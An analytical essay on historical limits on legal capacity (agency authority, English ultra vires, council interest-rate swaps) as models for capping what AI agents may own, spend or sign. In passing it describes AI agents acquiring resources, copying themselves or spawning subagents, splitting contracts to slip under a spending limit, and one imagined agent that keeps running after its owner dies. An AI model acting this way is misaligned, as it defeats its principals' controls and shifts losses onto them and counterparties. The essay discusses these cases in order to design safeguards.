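# Limits on legal capacity as models for capping what AI agents can own, spend and sign

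## What legal capacity is, and what a ceiling on an AI agent must specify

Legal capacity is the power to own property, make binding contracts, and sue and be sued. Most adults and companies have it with no limit on how much they can own or spend. But legislatures and courts have also dealt with actors whose capacity is limited. English companies could once carry on only the business stated in their founding documents. Some corporations could own property only up to a stated value, and people under guardianship could not spend their own money without a guardian's approval.

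AI agents have renewed interest in these old limits. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, selling or running software, with little human supervision. A ceiling is a legal maximum on what an actor may hold, spend or commit to. Whether a ceiling could constrain an AI agent depends a good deal on what the ceiling applies to. The two main candidates are the agent's own legal capacity, if it ever has any, and its authority to act for somebody else.

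### Personality, capacity and authority

Suppose a furniture manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy timber. The agent may choose suppliers and sign contracts, as long as no contract commits the company to more than $100,000. A sawmill offers a discount for a longer deal, and the agent signs for 24 monthly deliveries at $6,000 each, a total of $144,000.

The manufacturer and the sawmill are both legal persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the dominant account of legal personality, the "orthodox theory", which holds that a legal person is a subject of legal rights or duties. Personality on this view doesn't depend on biology, so ships and municipalities have it as well as people. Capacity is narrower than personality. A five-year-old is a legal person and can inherit a house, but cannot make a binding contract to sell it.

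Authority is an agent's power to bind the person it acts for, whom lawyers call the principal. A human purchasing manager who signs a contract to buy timber for a manufacturer needs only authority, because the contract relies on the manufacturer's legal capacity. Whether the manager could personally afford the timber is irrelevant.

Liebman contrasts the orthodox account with a rival, the "bundle theory", which treats personality as a cluster of separate rights and duties. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki developed this theory. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes granting the rights and duties separately, as needed, so that an AI agent might make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote or anyone's agreement that it is conscious. The proposal is modelled on property, where ownership also divides into separate rights, so that a tenant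 can live in a house without being able to sell it. Separating the bundle in this way determines which powers an actor has. A ceiling goes further by limiting the extent of a given power, for example by allowing an agent to make contracts only up to $100,000.

### What happens to the timber contract

It helps to suppose first that the buyer was a human employee, since judges built the law of agency around people.

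The employee had no actual authority for this contract. Actual authority is what the principal has granted, including implied authority, which fills gaps in the instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who must send a document overnight for up to $100. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 one is within implied authority if the choice is reasonable. Spending $150 is not, and if a court finds that the overspend exceeded the agent's authority, the agent owes the principal the extra $50. By the same reasoning, the timber buyer owes the manufacturer $44,000.

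That settles matters between the manufacturer and its employee, but the sawmill may be able to rely on apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent has authority. If the manufacturer introduced the employee as its timber buyer and paid several earlier invoices of this size without complaint, the sawmill can probably enforce the whole $144,000. The $100,000 limit was a private instruction that the sawmill had no way of seeing. If every order form had said that orders above $100,000 required a director's signature, the sawmill's belief would not have been reasonable and its claim would fail.

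Even then, the manufacturer can become a party to the contract through ratification. A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, and the act then counts as authorised from the start. Conduct can count as approval, so a manufacturer that learns the terms and keeps accepting timber at the discounted price has very likely ratified the contract. Ratification applies to the whole contract, so the manufacturer cannot ratify only the first $100,000.

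If the employee had no apparent authority and the manufacturer did not ratify the contract, the manufacturer owes nothing under it. The sawmill can instead sue the employee for breaching an implied promise that the authority existed.

If the AI agent takes the employee's place again, two of these results no longer hold. The manufacturer cannot recover its $44,000 from the AI agent, and a disappointed sawmill cannot sue it, because the AI agent owns nothing and no court would hear a claim against it. Riedl and Desai note more generally that agency law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, and that software faces neither. The loss therefore stays with the manufacturer or the sawmill, unless one of them has a claim against the firm that supplied the AI agent.

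The example also shows why a ceiling that exists only as an instruction is weak. Such a ceiling limits authority, and under the doctrine of apparent authority, hidden limits on authority do not bind outsiders. A limit on capacity is harsher. An act beyond capacity is ultra vires ("beyond the powers"), and in the strict form of that doctrine, neither the sawmill's honest belief nor the manufacturer's later approval can make the contract valid.

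### Where AI agents stand today

AI agents have no legal capacity, and in American law they are probably not agents in the legal sense either. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) reports an apparent consensus that they are not, and traces it to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law. According to the Restatement, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them," though it qualifies this with the words "at present". Only a person can be a principal or an agent, but the Restatement's list of persons includes any entity that has "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". So a legislature that gave an AI system legal capacity would also make it eligible to be an agent.

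Scholars disagree about whether to keep this rule. Some of those Kolt cites would apply agency law whenever a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent. Simon Chesterman warns that agency law could then release the user in the cases where an AI agent strays furthest from its authority, because a principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual and apparent authority. Matthew Oliver makes a related objection about accidents and other civil wrongs. A principal's liability for these depends on how much control it exercises over the agent, so operators could escape liability by controlling their AI agents less. Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems without asserting that it applies.

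The dispute may not matter much for the timber contract. If the AI agent is a tool, the manufacturer has in effect sent the acceptance, and its private limit on the agent is no defence unless the sawmill had reason to know that something had gone wrong. Apparent authority leads to much the same result.

Legislation on electronic commerce also treats the user as the contracting party. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that acts without a person's review at the time, a definition that the law firm Baker McKenzie considers broad enough for modern AI agents. The term describes a kind of technology and gives the program no legal capacity. Under the Act, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".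 Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law behind most state legislation on the subject, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. But E-SIGN leaves it to the courts to decide when an action is attributable, and a purchase above a known limit is an obvious candidate for dispute.

Outside contract law, a California statute enacted in 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that they can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

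Several states have gone further and legislated against AI personhood itself. Idaho was the first, providing in 2022 that AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's 2024 act forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in a similar list. In April 2026 Tennessee instead enacted a definition of "person" for its state code that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Liebman shows that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their 2023 bill and passed only a general definition of "person", although the state often appears in lists of these bans.

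More such laws may follow. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with such laws or bills by June 2026, including Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) records a "do pass" report for it in April.

None of this stops an AI agent from running something that is already a legal person. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* section expressly leaves the standing of existing corporations and other business entities unchanged. Liebman mentions an article in which Linda Halsey urges Idaho to repeal the AI ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. The more ambitious proposals also put an AI agent in control of a company, such as the artificial intelligence company (AIC)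 of Delaware's 2026 draft bill or the algorithmic corporation (A-corp). If AI agents come to hold property in something like their own right, they will probably do so through a company, and a ceiling would then have to bind the company.

### Ceilings, floors and caps on liability

Suppose the manufacturer moves its timber buying into a small company that the AI agent runs, and the law governing that company contains a figure of $100,000. That figure could mean any of three things.

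A $100,000 ceiling means that the company may never hold, spend or commit more than that amount. A $100,000 floor means that the company must always keep at least that much capital, so that it can pay those it harms. A $100,000 cap on the owner's liability means that the manufacturer, as owner, will never have to pay more than that amount towards the company's debts, however large they are.

Suppose a mistake by the AI agent halts another firm's production line and costs that firm $250,000. With only the floor in place, the injured firm should be able to collect at least $100,000 from the company and may collect the full amount. With only a ceiling on holdings, it can collect at most $100,000 from the company. With only the liability cap, it can collect whatever the company owns, which may be nothing, plus up to $100,000 from the manufacturer. The ceiling does not prevent or limit the harm,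 because an AI agent can cause losses far larger than the amount it holds.

The rules can also conflict. A low ceiling on holdings leaves little to compensate victims, and a company could not obey a ceiling set below the floor. A liability cap with no floor and no ceiling lets an owner keep the profits of a company that owns almost nothing and promises millions. Current proposals for AI-run companies mostly contain floors and stated purposes. Neither limits how much the company may own, though both are easy to mistake for limits on size.

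There are three reasons to want an upper bound. The first is to limit losses. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, and Kolt quotes computer scientists who warn of financial loss when AI agents use banking tools. With a maximum, the largest possible loss would be known in advance. The second is to prevent AI systems from accumulating economic power. Researchers already test whether AI agents can copy themselves and acquire resources, for instance by creating a Bitcoin wallet. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner's death. A ceiling would keep such a system small. The third is to keep people in control of large decisions by requiring a person's approval for every commitment above a certain size.

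### Four questions for any ceiling

*Whose holdings count?* The timber agent could have stayed within its instructions by signing two contracts for $72,000 each, or by having a copy of itself sign the second. Under an old rule of agency law, an agent may not appoint a subagent without the principal's consent, except in an emergency, but Kolt notes that AutoGPT, an early and rather unreliable AI agent, could already create subagents to help with its tasks. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a ceiling that applies to each AI agent separately hardly limits the total. The ceiling therefore needs an aggregation rule, which adds together the holdings of separate entities under common control. Applying that rule requires someone to establish who controls each entity, and the ownerless system that Leibo and colleagues describe may have no controller.

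A ceiling must specify what it measures. The $144,000 contract exceeds a $100,000 limit on total commitments, but it is within a $100,000 limit on annual spending, because the manufacturer pays $72,000 a year, and within a $10,000 limit on any single payment. A limit on property owned would not apply until the timber arrived, and perhaps not then, if the workshop uses the wood as fast as it comes. Some commitments, such as a promise to cover another firm's losses, have no price when the parties sign them. For an AI agent, computing power may matter as much as money, and the agent can rent it without owning any.

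*Who checks before the transaction?* The sawmill could, if it had a record of the limit to consult. Company law once relied on constructive notice, the rule that people are treated as knowing what a public filing says, whether or not they read it. A public filing works reasonably well for a fixed limit but not for a running total, because the sawmill sees only its own contract and not the ones the AI agent signed with two other sawmills that morning. A bank or payment network sees more, but only the payments that pass through it. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring can keep up with AI agents that operate at great speed and scale, and discusses proposals for real-time surveillance, activity logs, and identifiers that mark an AI agent's involvement. The sawmill would learn from an identifier that it was dealing with an AI agent, but not how much of the limit was left, and a log is mainly useful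 after the transaction.

A ceiling must specify what happens to a transaction above the limit. If the contract is void, it never had effect, and the sawmill bears the cost of any timber it has already cut to order. If it is voidable, it stands until the protected party cancels it. If that party is the manufacturer, it can wait, then keep the contract if timber prices rise or cancel it if they fall. This gives a valuable option to a company that failed to control its own software. A legislature could instead leave the contract in force and fine someone. That protects the sawmill, but the fine has to fall on a person or company with something to lose because, as Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write in a passage Kolt quotes, "robots don't necessarily care about money". The remaining option is to block the transaction before it happens, which avoids litigation if the block stops the signature. If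 a bank merely declines the monthly payments, the manufacturer still owes the sawmill $144,000.

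## Company purpose clauses in England, 1875 to 2006

English law long limited the kinds of business a company could carry on. From 1856 every company formed under the general companies legislation had to state its objects in a memorandum of association, a founding document that anyone could inspect. From 1875 the courts treated any contract outside those objects as void. The rule applied regardless of size, so a company formed to make railway wagons could spend any sum on wagons but could not open even a small bakery. Lawyers spent most of a century drafting memoranda to avoid the rule before Parliament dismantled it between 1972 and 2006.

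### The Belgian railway

The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company stated in its memorandum that it would make and sell railway carriages and wagons, deal in timber, coal and metals, and carry on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors then bought a concession for a railway from Antwerp to Tournai in Belgium and hired a contractor, Riche, to build it. The company later abandoned the project. Riche sued for breach of contract, and the company argued that it had never had the power to make the contract.

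Riche's lawyers argued that the company could build a railway because its objects included the business of "general contractors". In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, refused to read that phrase apart from the words "mechanical engineers" beside it, because on its own it would have let a wagon maker sell marine insurance. The objects therefore covered making things for railways but not building a railway.

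Riche also argued that the shareholders had approved the contract. The Lords held that even unanimous approval would have made no difference, because a principal can ratify only what it could have authorised beforehand. The Companies Act 1862 made the statement of objects a condition of the company's existence and gave shareholders no power to change it, so they could not have authorised a Belgian railway. Lord Cairns explained that the memorandum fixed the "ambit and extent of vitality and power" that the law gave the company, and that the company could do nothing beyond it. The Labour MP Elystan Morgan read this explanation to the Commons a century later (Hansard, 1972).

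A contract outside a company's stated purposes was void because the company lacked the capacity to make it. The contract was not illegal, since the company had broken no prohibition. Goldenberg (1975) stresses this point in *The Doctrine of Ultra Vires*, a paper on reforming the law of Alberta, where the English rule still applied.

Since 1855 shareholders in a limited company had not had to pay its debts, so creditors could look only to the company's own assets. *From Ultra Vires to Agency* (1986) gives the usual justification for strictly limiting a company's capacity, which is that it protected investors and creditors by stopping the company from dissipating those assets in unauthorised activities. For example, someone who bought shares in a wagon maker, or lent it money, would not end up paying for a foreign railway.

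### How drafters got round the rule

A company had implied powers to do whatever its objects reasonably required, such as renting a workshop or hiring clerks, so the courts did not require it to list every step. But before 1890 a company could not change its objects at all, and for decades afterwards it needed a court's approval. Drafters therefore wrote longer lists of objects at the start, to cover other businesses the company might later want to enter.

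At first judges resisted by looking for a company's main object and treating its other stated objects as ways of achieving it. In 1882 the Court of Appeal held that the German Date Coffee Company's main object had failed and wound the company up. The company had planned to make a coffee substitute from dates under a German patent. It never got the patent, but it was making and selling date coffee in Hamburg without one, and most of its shareholders wanted to carry on.

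Drafters responded with a clause declaring each object independent of the others. Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates had one at the end of its list of about thirty objects, which included dealing in shares. The company underwrote a share issue by an oil company, meaning that it promised to take any shares the public did not buy. Both companies failed. The oil company's liquidator, Brougham, claimed the money due on the shares. The rubber company's liquidator, Cotman, argued that a rubber company had no power to underwrite oil shares.

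In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) the House of Lords found for Brougham. The judges disliked the clause, and Lord Wrenbury complained that drafters were burying a company's real object under a mass of words. But the registrar of companies had accepted the memorandum, and the Lords applied it as it stood. Lord Parker restated the theory behind the rule, which was that subscribers could learn from the memorandum how the company might use their money and outsiders could infer from it how far the company's powers went. A list of thirty unconnected businesses gave either group little help in doing so.

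The last step was to let the directors decide what else the company could do. The Court of Appeal considered such a clause in *Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966). Bell Houses developed housing estates, and its chairman, Randal Bell, ran it more or less alone. He had come to know lenders through this work, and when he learned that City Wall needed £1 million in bridging finance, he introduced it to one. Bell Houses claimed a fee of £20,000, which City Wall refused to pay. On the Friday before the trial, City Wall's barrister raised a new defence. He argued that finding money for other developers was outside Bell Houses' objects, so any contract for the fee was void.

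The rule was not meant to protect City Wall, which had neither invested in Bell Houses nor lent it anything. City Wall had also already received the introduction it was refusing to pay for. The trial judge nevertheless accepted the defence and dismissed the claim.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The company's objects allowed it to carry on any other business that the directors thought it could advantageously combine with its existing ones. The court held that an honest opinion was enough, even if it was unsound. Since the board had left Bell to run the company, the company's capacity depended largely on what he thought would be good for business.

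Listing an activity as an independent object did not always bring it within a company's capacity. Introductions Ltd began in 1951 by providing services to foreign visitors and later turned to breeding pigs. Its memorandum listed borrowing as an independent object, and a bank lent it money for the pigs. In 1969 the Court of Appeal held that borrowing could not be an end in itself. The bank had a copy of the memorandum and knew what the money was for, so the loan was void and the bank also lost its security. The loan would have been valid if the memorandum had listed livestock breeding as an object.

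### The unpaid coke bill

A bank could be expected to read a company's memorandum, but trade suppliers rarely did. *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953) shows that they could go unpaid if their contracts fell outside the company's stated purposes.

Jon Beauforte, a company with the power to make gowns, made veneered panels instead. It had a factory built for them and ordered coke to fuel it. After the company went into liquidation, the liquidator refused to pay the builder, the coke supplier or the veneer supplier, and the High Court upheld all three refusals.

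The coke supplier had the best case. Dressmakers also heat their workshops, and a supplier who reasonably believed that the fuel was for an authorised business could expect payment. But the company had ordered the coke on notepaper that described it as a maker of veneered panels, so the supplier knew what the coke was for. Under the doctrine of constructive notice, the law also treated the supplier as knowing that panels were outside the company's objects, because the memorandum was on a public register. Goldenberg points out that the supplier in fact had no idea that anything was wrong.

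Goldenberg calls constructive notice unrealistic and contrary to the way businesses work. He adds that reading the register would not have protected outsiders, who still had to judge, at their own risk, whether a transaction fell within the purpose clause. After *Bell Houses*, that could mean judging what the directors honestly thought.

### Did the rule protect creditors?

The Labour MP Denzil Davies gave the best defence of the rule in the 1972 Commons debate. He described a bank that lends to a company on the strength of its profits in one line of business. If the company then goes off on "a frolic of its own" (Hansard's report) in another line, under the rule the new creditors will not rank equally with the bank.

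An invented example supports Davies's point. Suppose a gown company fails with £10,000 left, owing £10,000 to cloth merchants and £10,000 to the suppliers of an unauthorised panel factory. If the panel contracts are void, the cloth merchants recover everything and the panel suppliers get nothing. If the contracts are valid, each group recovers half. The old rule gains the cloth merchants £5,000 but preserves none of the company's assets. The company has built the factory and lost money on it either way, and the rule only changes which creditors bear the loss.

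The rule could have preserved assets only by stopping the factory, which required either suppliers to check the memorandum and decline the work or existing creditors to intervene. Suppliers did not check, and, at least in Canada, existing creditors could not intervene. Goldenberg traces several attempts there. Some argued that a company held borrowed money on trust and must not spend it on unauthorised business. In *Page v Austin* (1884), a judge of the Supreme Court of Canada answered that creditors had no greater rights over a company's property than over an individual debtor's, so they had no say in what a solvent company did.

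Shareholders could intervene, and a few did. Davies mentioned *Parke v Daily News*, a 1962 case in which a shareholder stopped a newspaper company from making what amounted to redundancy payments to its staff. But shareholders could object only to acts outside the company's objects, and by then very few acts fell outside them. William Grieve, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that people who thought they were investing in a gold mine might find themselves with shares in a fish and chip shop. The daughter of Sir Henry d'Avigdor-Goldsmid, a banker, was a director of a small music publisher that had the power to build a canal.

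D'Avigdor-Goldsmid also said that in his long career he had never known a company to use ultra vires as a reason for not paying its bills. Grieve, a barrister, remembered it as a common defence in earlier years. Both may well be right, because a company that wants to keep trading has good reason to pay its suppliers. The defence would appeal mostly to liquidators and to firms already in court, whom a barrister meets more often than a banker does.

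Keith Stainton, another Conservative, interrupted to suggest that restricting a company's borrowing powers would protect creditors better. Davies replied that borrowing limits were outside the debate. But Stainton had a good point, because banks usually worry about how much a company owes, and an objects clause did not limit that.

### Repeal in stages

The Cohen Committee (1945), which the government had asked to review company law, proposed abolishing the rule in dealings with outsiders by giving every company the same powers as an individual in those dealings. The objects clause would survive only as a contract between the company and its shareholders about what the directors could do. The committee gave the example of a company that runs taxis without the power to do so. The firm that sold it the taxis and the drivers it employed might have no right to payment.

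Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister responsible, accepted the committee's recommendations "in full" (Hansard, 1945), but the Companies Act 1948 did not fully implement them. The Act let shareholders change a company's objects by special resolution, normally without going to court, but kept ultra vires because Cripps's department, the Board of Trade, foresaw serious difficulties in abolishing it.

The main difficulty with repeal, as the Jenkins Committee explained in 1962, was that a company can act only through directors and other agents, and giving the company unlimited capacity does not settle how much authority they have. If the memorandum could still restrict the directors, and outsiders still had constructive notice of it, the coke supplier would lose anyway, because the directors would have had no authority to order the coke even though the company had the capacity to buy it. Repeal therefore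 had to deal with capacity, directors' authority and constructive notice together. The committee opposed a general repeal and recommended protecting outsiders who acted in good faith, although Furmston (1961), in *Notes of Cases*, had reported a wide feeling that the doctrine was "productive only of injustice".

Parliament finally limited the effect of purpose clauses because Britain was joining the European Economic Community. A 1968 directive required member states to hold companies to acts outside their objects, but allowed an exception where the outsider knew the act was outside them. Section 9(1) of the European Communities Act 1972 therefore treated any transaction "decided on by the directors" as within the company's capacity, in favour of outsiders who acted in good faith. Those outsiders no longer had to enquire about limits in the memorandum or articles (the company's internal rules).

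The wording of section 9(1) left gaps, and MPs identified several before the bill passed. Charles Fletcher-Cooke, who supported the change, worried that a company could still escape liability if a managing director had acted without the board. Sir Elwyn Jones, who opposed it, wondered whether a fraudulent managing director could sell a trusting foreigner a slice of the M1 motorway and leave the company to pay damages. The section also protected only outsiders, so an outsider could still plead ultra vires against a company, as City Wall had in *Bell Houses*.

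The courts then narrowed the doctrine further. In *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel Corporation*, reported in 1986, Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson distinguished acts beyond a company's capacity from abuses of powers it did have. According to the passage that legalguide.ie reproduces, an act beyond capacity is wholly void whatever the outsider knew, and the company can recover money it has paid. An abuse of power binds the company unless the outsider had notice of it. This distinction moved most disputes into the second category. An article in the Estates Gazette calls it "one more nail in the coffin of ultra vires" that a loan for an unauthorised purpose was now within the company's capacity if the memorandum permitted borrowing.

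After a report by Dan Prentice of Oxford University, the Companies Act 1989 provided that nothing in a memorandum could invalidate a company's act for lack of capacity. The Act also reversed the other half of *Ashbury* by letting shareholders ratify an act outside the objects by special resolution. UK Corporator's *Objects Clause and Section 3A of the Companies Act 1985?* describes another change, which let a company avoid a long list of objects by stating that it was a "general commercial company". The 1989 Act would also have abolished constructive notice generally, but ministers never brought that provision into force.

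Under section 31 of the *Companies Act 2006*, in force since October 2009, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them. Section 39 prevents anyone from challenging a company's act on the ground that something in its constitution deprived it of capacity. Section 40 addresses the problem the Jenkins Committee had identified by treating the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in its constitution, in favour of a person dealing with the company in good faith. That person need not enquire about limits, and the law presumes good faith unless someone proves otherwise. Constructive notice therefore no longer applies to these transactions, although it has not been abolished generally.

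Older companies keep their objects clauses, which now count as part of their articles. Reed Smith's *Remember the memorandum* (2017) warns that their interpretation can still be uncertain.

### What is left of the limit

A company can still restrict itself, but the restriction has little effect on outsiders. Suppose the manufacturer in the previous section's timber contract is an English company whose articles forbid any contract above £100,000, and its directors sign one with the sawmill for £144,000. The sawmill can enforce the contract. It can probably do so even if it has read the articles, because under section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006*, knowing that an act is beyond the directors' powers is not, by itself, bad faith. Under the ordinary law of agency, by contrast, a sawmill that knew of the limit would lose.

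The limit still has some force inside the company. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the plan, but only until the company has a legal obligation to the sawmill. Directors must follow the company's constitution, and the company can claim its losses from those who do not. If a director owns the sawmill, the contract is voidable, and the company can recover the director's gains whether or not it cancels.

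Charities get more protection. If the manufacturer is a charitable company, the sawmill can rely on sections 39 and 40 only if it did not know that it was dealing with a charity, or if it gave full value and did not know that the contract broke the articles. Anyone who claims that the sawmill knew must prove it, so the test is still actual knowledge. These reforms do not cover public bodies such as local councils, whose contracts can still be void for lack of capacity.

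Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, made a similar change. Under section 124 of its General Corporation Law, no corporate act is invalid merely because the corporation lacked capacity or power. Shareholders can still seek an injunction, the corporation can sue its directors and officers, and the state's attorney general can sue to stop unauthorised business or dissolve the corporation. Delaware goes further than England on contracts already signed. A court may set one aside at a shareholder's request if all the parties to the contract are before the court and setting it aside is fair. The court may compensate the other side for its losses, but not for the profits it expected. Few shareholders have a reason to make such a request, since most Delaware corporations state their purpose as any lawful business.

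Over 130 years, English law stopped treating contracts outside a company's purposes as void and instead made managers answerable for them. The old rule put the loss on outsiders, most of whom had no practical way to prevent the breach, and gave a defence to anyone who wanted to escape a bad bargain, including debtors like City Wall. The new rule puts the responsibility on the people who decide to break the limit, but it works only if someone enforces it. At Bell Houses, the chairman controlled the company and sat on the board with his wife, so it is hard to see who would have sued before a liquidator was appointed. Even a successful claim against a director can recover only what the director is able to pay.

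For AI agents, the shift to answerable managers is the harder part to copy, because it depends on directors who owe duties and have their own money to lose. An AI agent that runs a company has neither. If contracts above a ceiling are to stay valid, the law will need to make some person or solvent firm liable for the excess. The drafting history is also a reason not to let an AI agent's operator write the limit, because companies that wrote their own purpose clauses soon drafted them so broadly that they restricted very little.

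## The English councils' interest-rate swaps

Local councils, which the company-law reforms left out, have only the powers that statute gives them. In 1991 the House of Lords held that no statute gave them the power to enter into interest-rate swaps. The decision voided the swaps between about 130 councils and about 80 banks, and the courts spent most of the next decade working out who had to repay whom.

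### How a swap works

In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither lends to the other. Suppose a bank promises to pay a council 9% a year on £10 million, and the council promises to pay the bank the market rate on the same sum. The £10 million, called the notional principal, is used only to calculate the payments. If the market rate is 7.5%, the bank pays the council the difference of £150,000. If it is 13%, the council pays the bank £400,000.

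Whether this is prudent depends on the council's other debts. A council that already pays 9% on a £10 million loan ends up, in effect, with a variable-rate loan, while a council with no such loan is betting that rates will fall. The Bank of England's *Local authority swaps* (1991) gives a respectable reason for the first kind of deal. Councils could borrow at very good fixed rates from a government lender, the Public Works Loan Board, and a fixed loan combined with a swap could cost less than an ordinary variable-rate loan.

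In some swaps, the bank also paid the council a lump sum at the start, which the council repaid over the following years by accepting worse terms, so the swap was partly a loan. In *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), the House of Lords said these payments particularly attracted councils subject to rate-capping, the central government's limit on local taxes, because the statutory controls did not apply to the money. Swaps therefore gave some councils a way around a numerical limit they were already under.

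### Hammersmith's bet

Hammersmith and Fulham, a borough in west London, began using swaps in December 1983 and traded heavily from April 1987. It eventually made 592 swaps with a total notional principal of £6,052 million, while its actual debt was £390 million. The notional figure overstates what the council could lose, but it had bet repeatedly in one direction, on a fall in interest rates. British base rates instead rose from 7.5% in May 1988 to 13% that November. A rise of that size costs £55 million a year on every £1 billion of such swaps. By February 1989 the estimated cost of closing all the contracts was about £300 million, or roughly £4,000 for each ratepayer.

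In June 1988 a banker who had recently joined Goldman Sachs's London swaps desk noticed how many of the firm's contracts were with Hammersmith. She called the Audit Commission, the national body responsible for council audits. The council's chief executive reportedly told the Commission not to worry, because everybody knew rates were going to fall. In August the council promised to suspend new swaps, but it soon resumed trading to try to recover its losses. Its elected members apparently did not know what the finance department was doing.

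The council stopped paying the banks in February 1989. Its auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful, and the council, which stood to escape enormous debts, supported him. The banks joined the case to defend their contracts.

### Why every council's swaps were void

Section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972 let councils do anything "calculated to facilitate", or "conducive or incidental to", their functions. The banks conceded that Hammersmith's swaps between April 1987 and July 1988 were unlawful, but argued that a council could use swaps to manage the interest on its real loans. The Court of Appeal accepted that argument. It also thought a council could lawfully make new swaps to limit the damage from earlier void ones.

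The House of Lords, in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), restored the trial court's ruling that all the swaps were unlawful. Borrowing was one of a council's functions, but Lord Templeman held that managing debt was not a function in itself. The other main ground, according to a summary by the barristers at Maitland Chambers, *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)*, was that Schedule 13 of the 1972 Act regulated council borrowing in detail and was inconsistent with an implied power to make swaps. Parliament had expressly given such a power to building societies but not to councils.

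The banks also argued that the borough, as a corporation created by royal charter, could do anything an individual could, even if the council acting for it could not. Lord Templeman called this argument absurd.

He also refused to distinguish hedging, which reduces a risk the council already has, from speculation. A council that swapped the interest on a real loan still gained or lost as rates moved, so he thought its swap differed from Hammersmith's bets only in size. This is the weakest part of the decision, since a council that swaps a variable rate for a fixed one gives up possible gains in return for knowing what it will pay. But every English council drew its powers from the same Act, and capacity does not depend on how prudently a council uses it, so a single small hedge was void, as were Hammersmith's 592 swaps.

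If the law had instead capped each council's swaps at the amount of its debt, Hammersmith would have had to stop at £390 million, and a council that hedged only its own loans could have carried on.

### What the banks lost

A bank usually offset each council swap with a matching one. In the earlier example, the bank might have agreed to receive 9% on £10 million from an insurance company and pay it the market rate. When the market rate reaches 13%, the council owes the bank £400,000 and the bank owes the insurer the same amount. If the council's contract is void, the bank still has to pay the insurer.

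In the High Court's *Re Interest Rate Swap Litigation* (1991), Mr Justice Hirst recorded the British Bankers' Association's estimate that replacing the lost swaps would cost the banks between £500 million and £560 million. If both sides returned everything they had received, the banks would get back only about £125 million net. By the end of October 1991, 203 lawsuits were in progress. A later estimate put the banks' total write-offs at £600 million.

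The banks wanted Parliament to validate the contracts retrospectively. Margaret Thatcher, while prime minister, had already rejected the Governor of the Bank of England's offer to mediate, calling the dispute "a matter to be settled by the courts" in a minute catalogued by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation as *Local Authority Swaps*. In May 1991 her successor's government also declined to change the parties' legal obligations, in an answer recorded in Hansard.

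Ordinary lenders to councils were much safer. According to Hansard, a minister reminded the Lords on the day of the *Hazell* judgment that under existing legislation these lenders did not have to ask whether a council had the power to borrow, and were entitled to repayment. Parliament had limited council borrowing without making lenders bear the cost of a breach. There was no such protection for swaps, which were new when councils began to use them.

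### Giving the money back

The law of restitution generally requires anyone who receives money under a void contract to return it. The swaps cases established much of the modern English law on how far this duty extends.

According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Westdeutsche*, Islington council received £2.5 million from the German bank Westdeutsche Landesbank in June 1987 and had paid back £1,354,474 when the payments stopped, so it still owed £1,145,526. By the time the case reached the Lords in 1996, the dispute was over whether the bank should get simple or compound interest. The bank argued for compound interest because, it said, Islington had held the money on trust for it from the start. The Lords rejected the trust and, by three votes to two, awarded only simple interest. A trust would also have let the bank claim ahead of other creditors if a recipient became insolvent, and without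 one a party to a void contract doesn't get that priority.

Restitution also applied to swaps that had ended without complaint. Kensington and Chelsea completed a five-year swap in September 1987 and made a net gain of £384,409. More than ten years later, the Court of Appeal held that the bank could recover that money.

Some payments were more than six years old, which is normally too late for a claim. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1998), the bank argued before the House of Lords that it had paid under a mistake about the law, so the six years ran from when it could have discovered the mistake. English courts had long refused to order the return of money paid under a mistake of law. The Lords unanimously abandoned that rule, but split three to two on whether the bank had made a mistake. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, thought a bank that followed the settled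 view of the law when it paid was not mistaken merely because judges later rejected that view. The majority disagreed, so a council could now face claims for payments from the early 1980s.

The Bank of England had objected to this outcome in 1991 because prudent councils would have to return their gains. Hammersmith, by contrast, was released from its future losses. Restitution is better than the old company rule in one respect, because it stops the party without capacity from keeping what it received and refusing to pay.

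### The Washington power bonds

Restitution works less well when the party without capacity never received the money, as American bondholders had found in 1983. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, had sold about $2.25 billion of bonds to build two nuclear power stations, Projects 4 and 5. Repayment depended on agreements with 88 utilities in the Pacific Northwest, each of which had promised to pay a share of the cost even if the stations never produced electricity. Costs rose, demand for power fell short of forecasts, and the agency abandoned both projects in January 1982.

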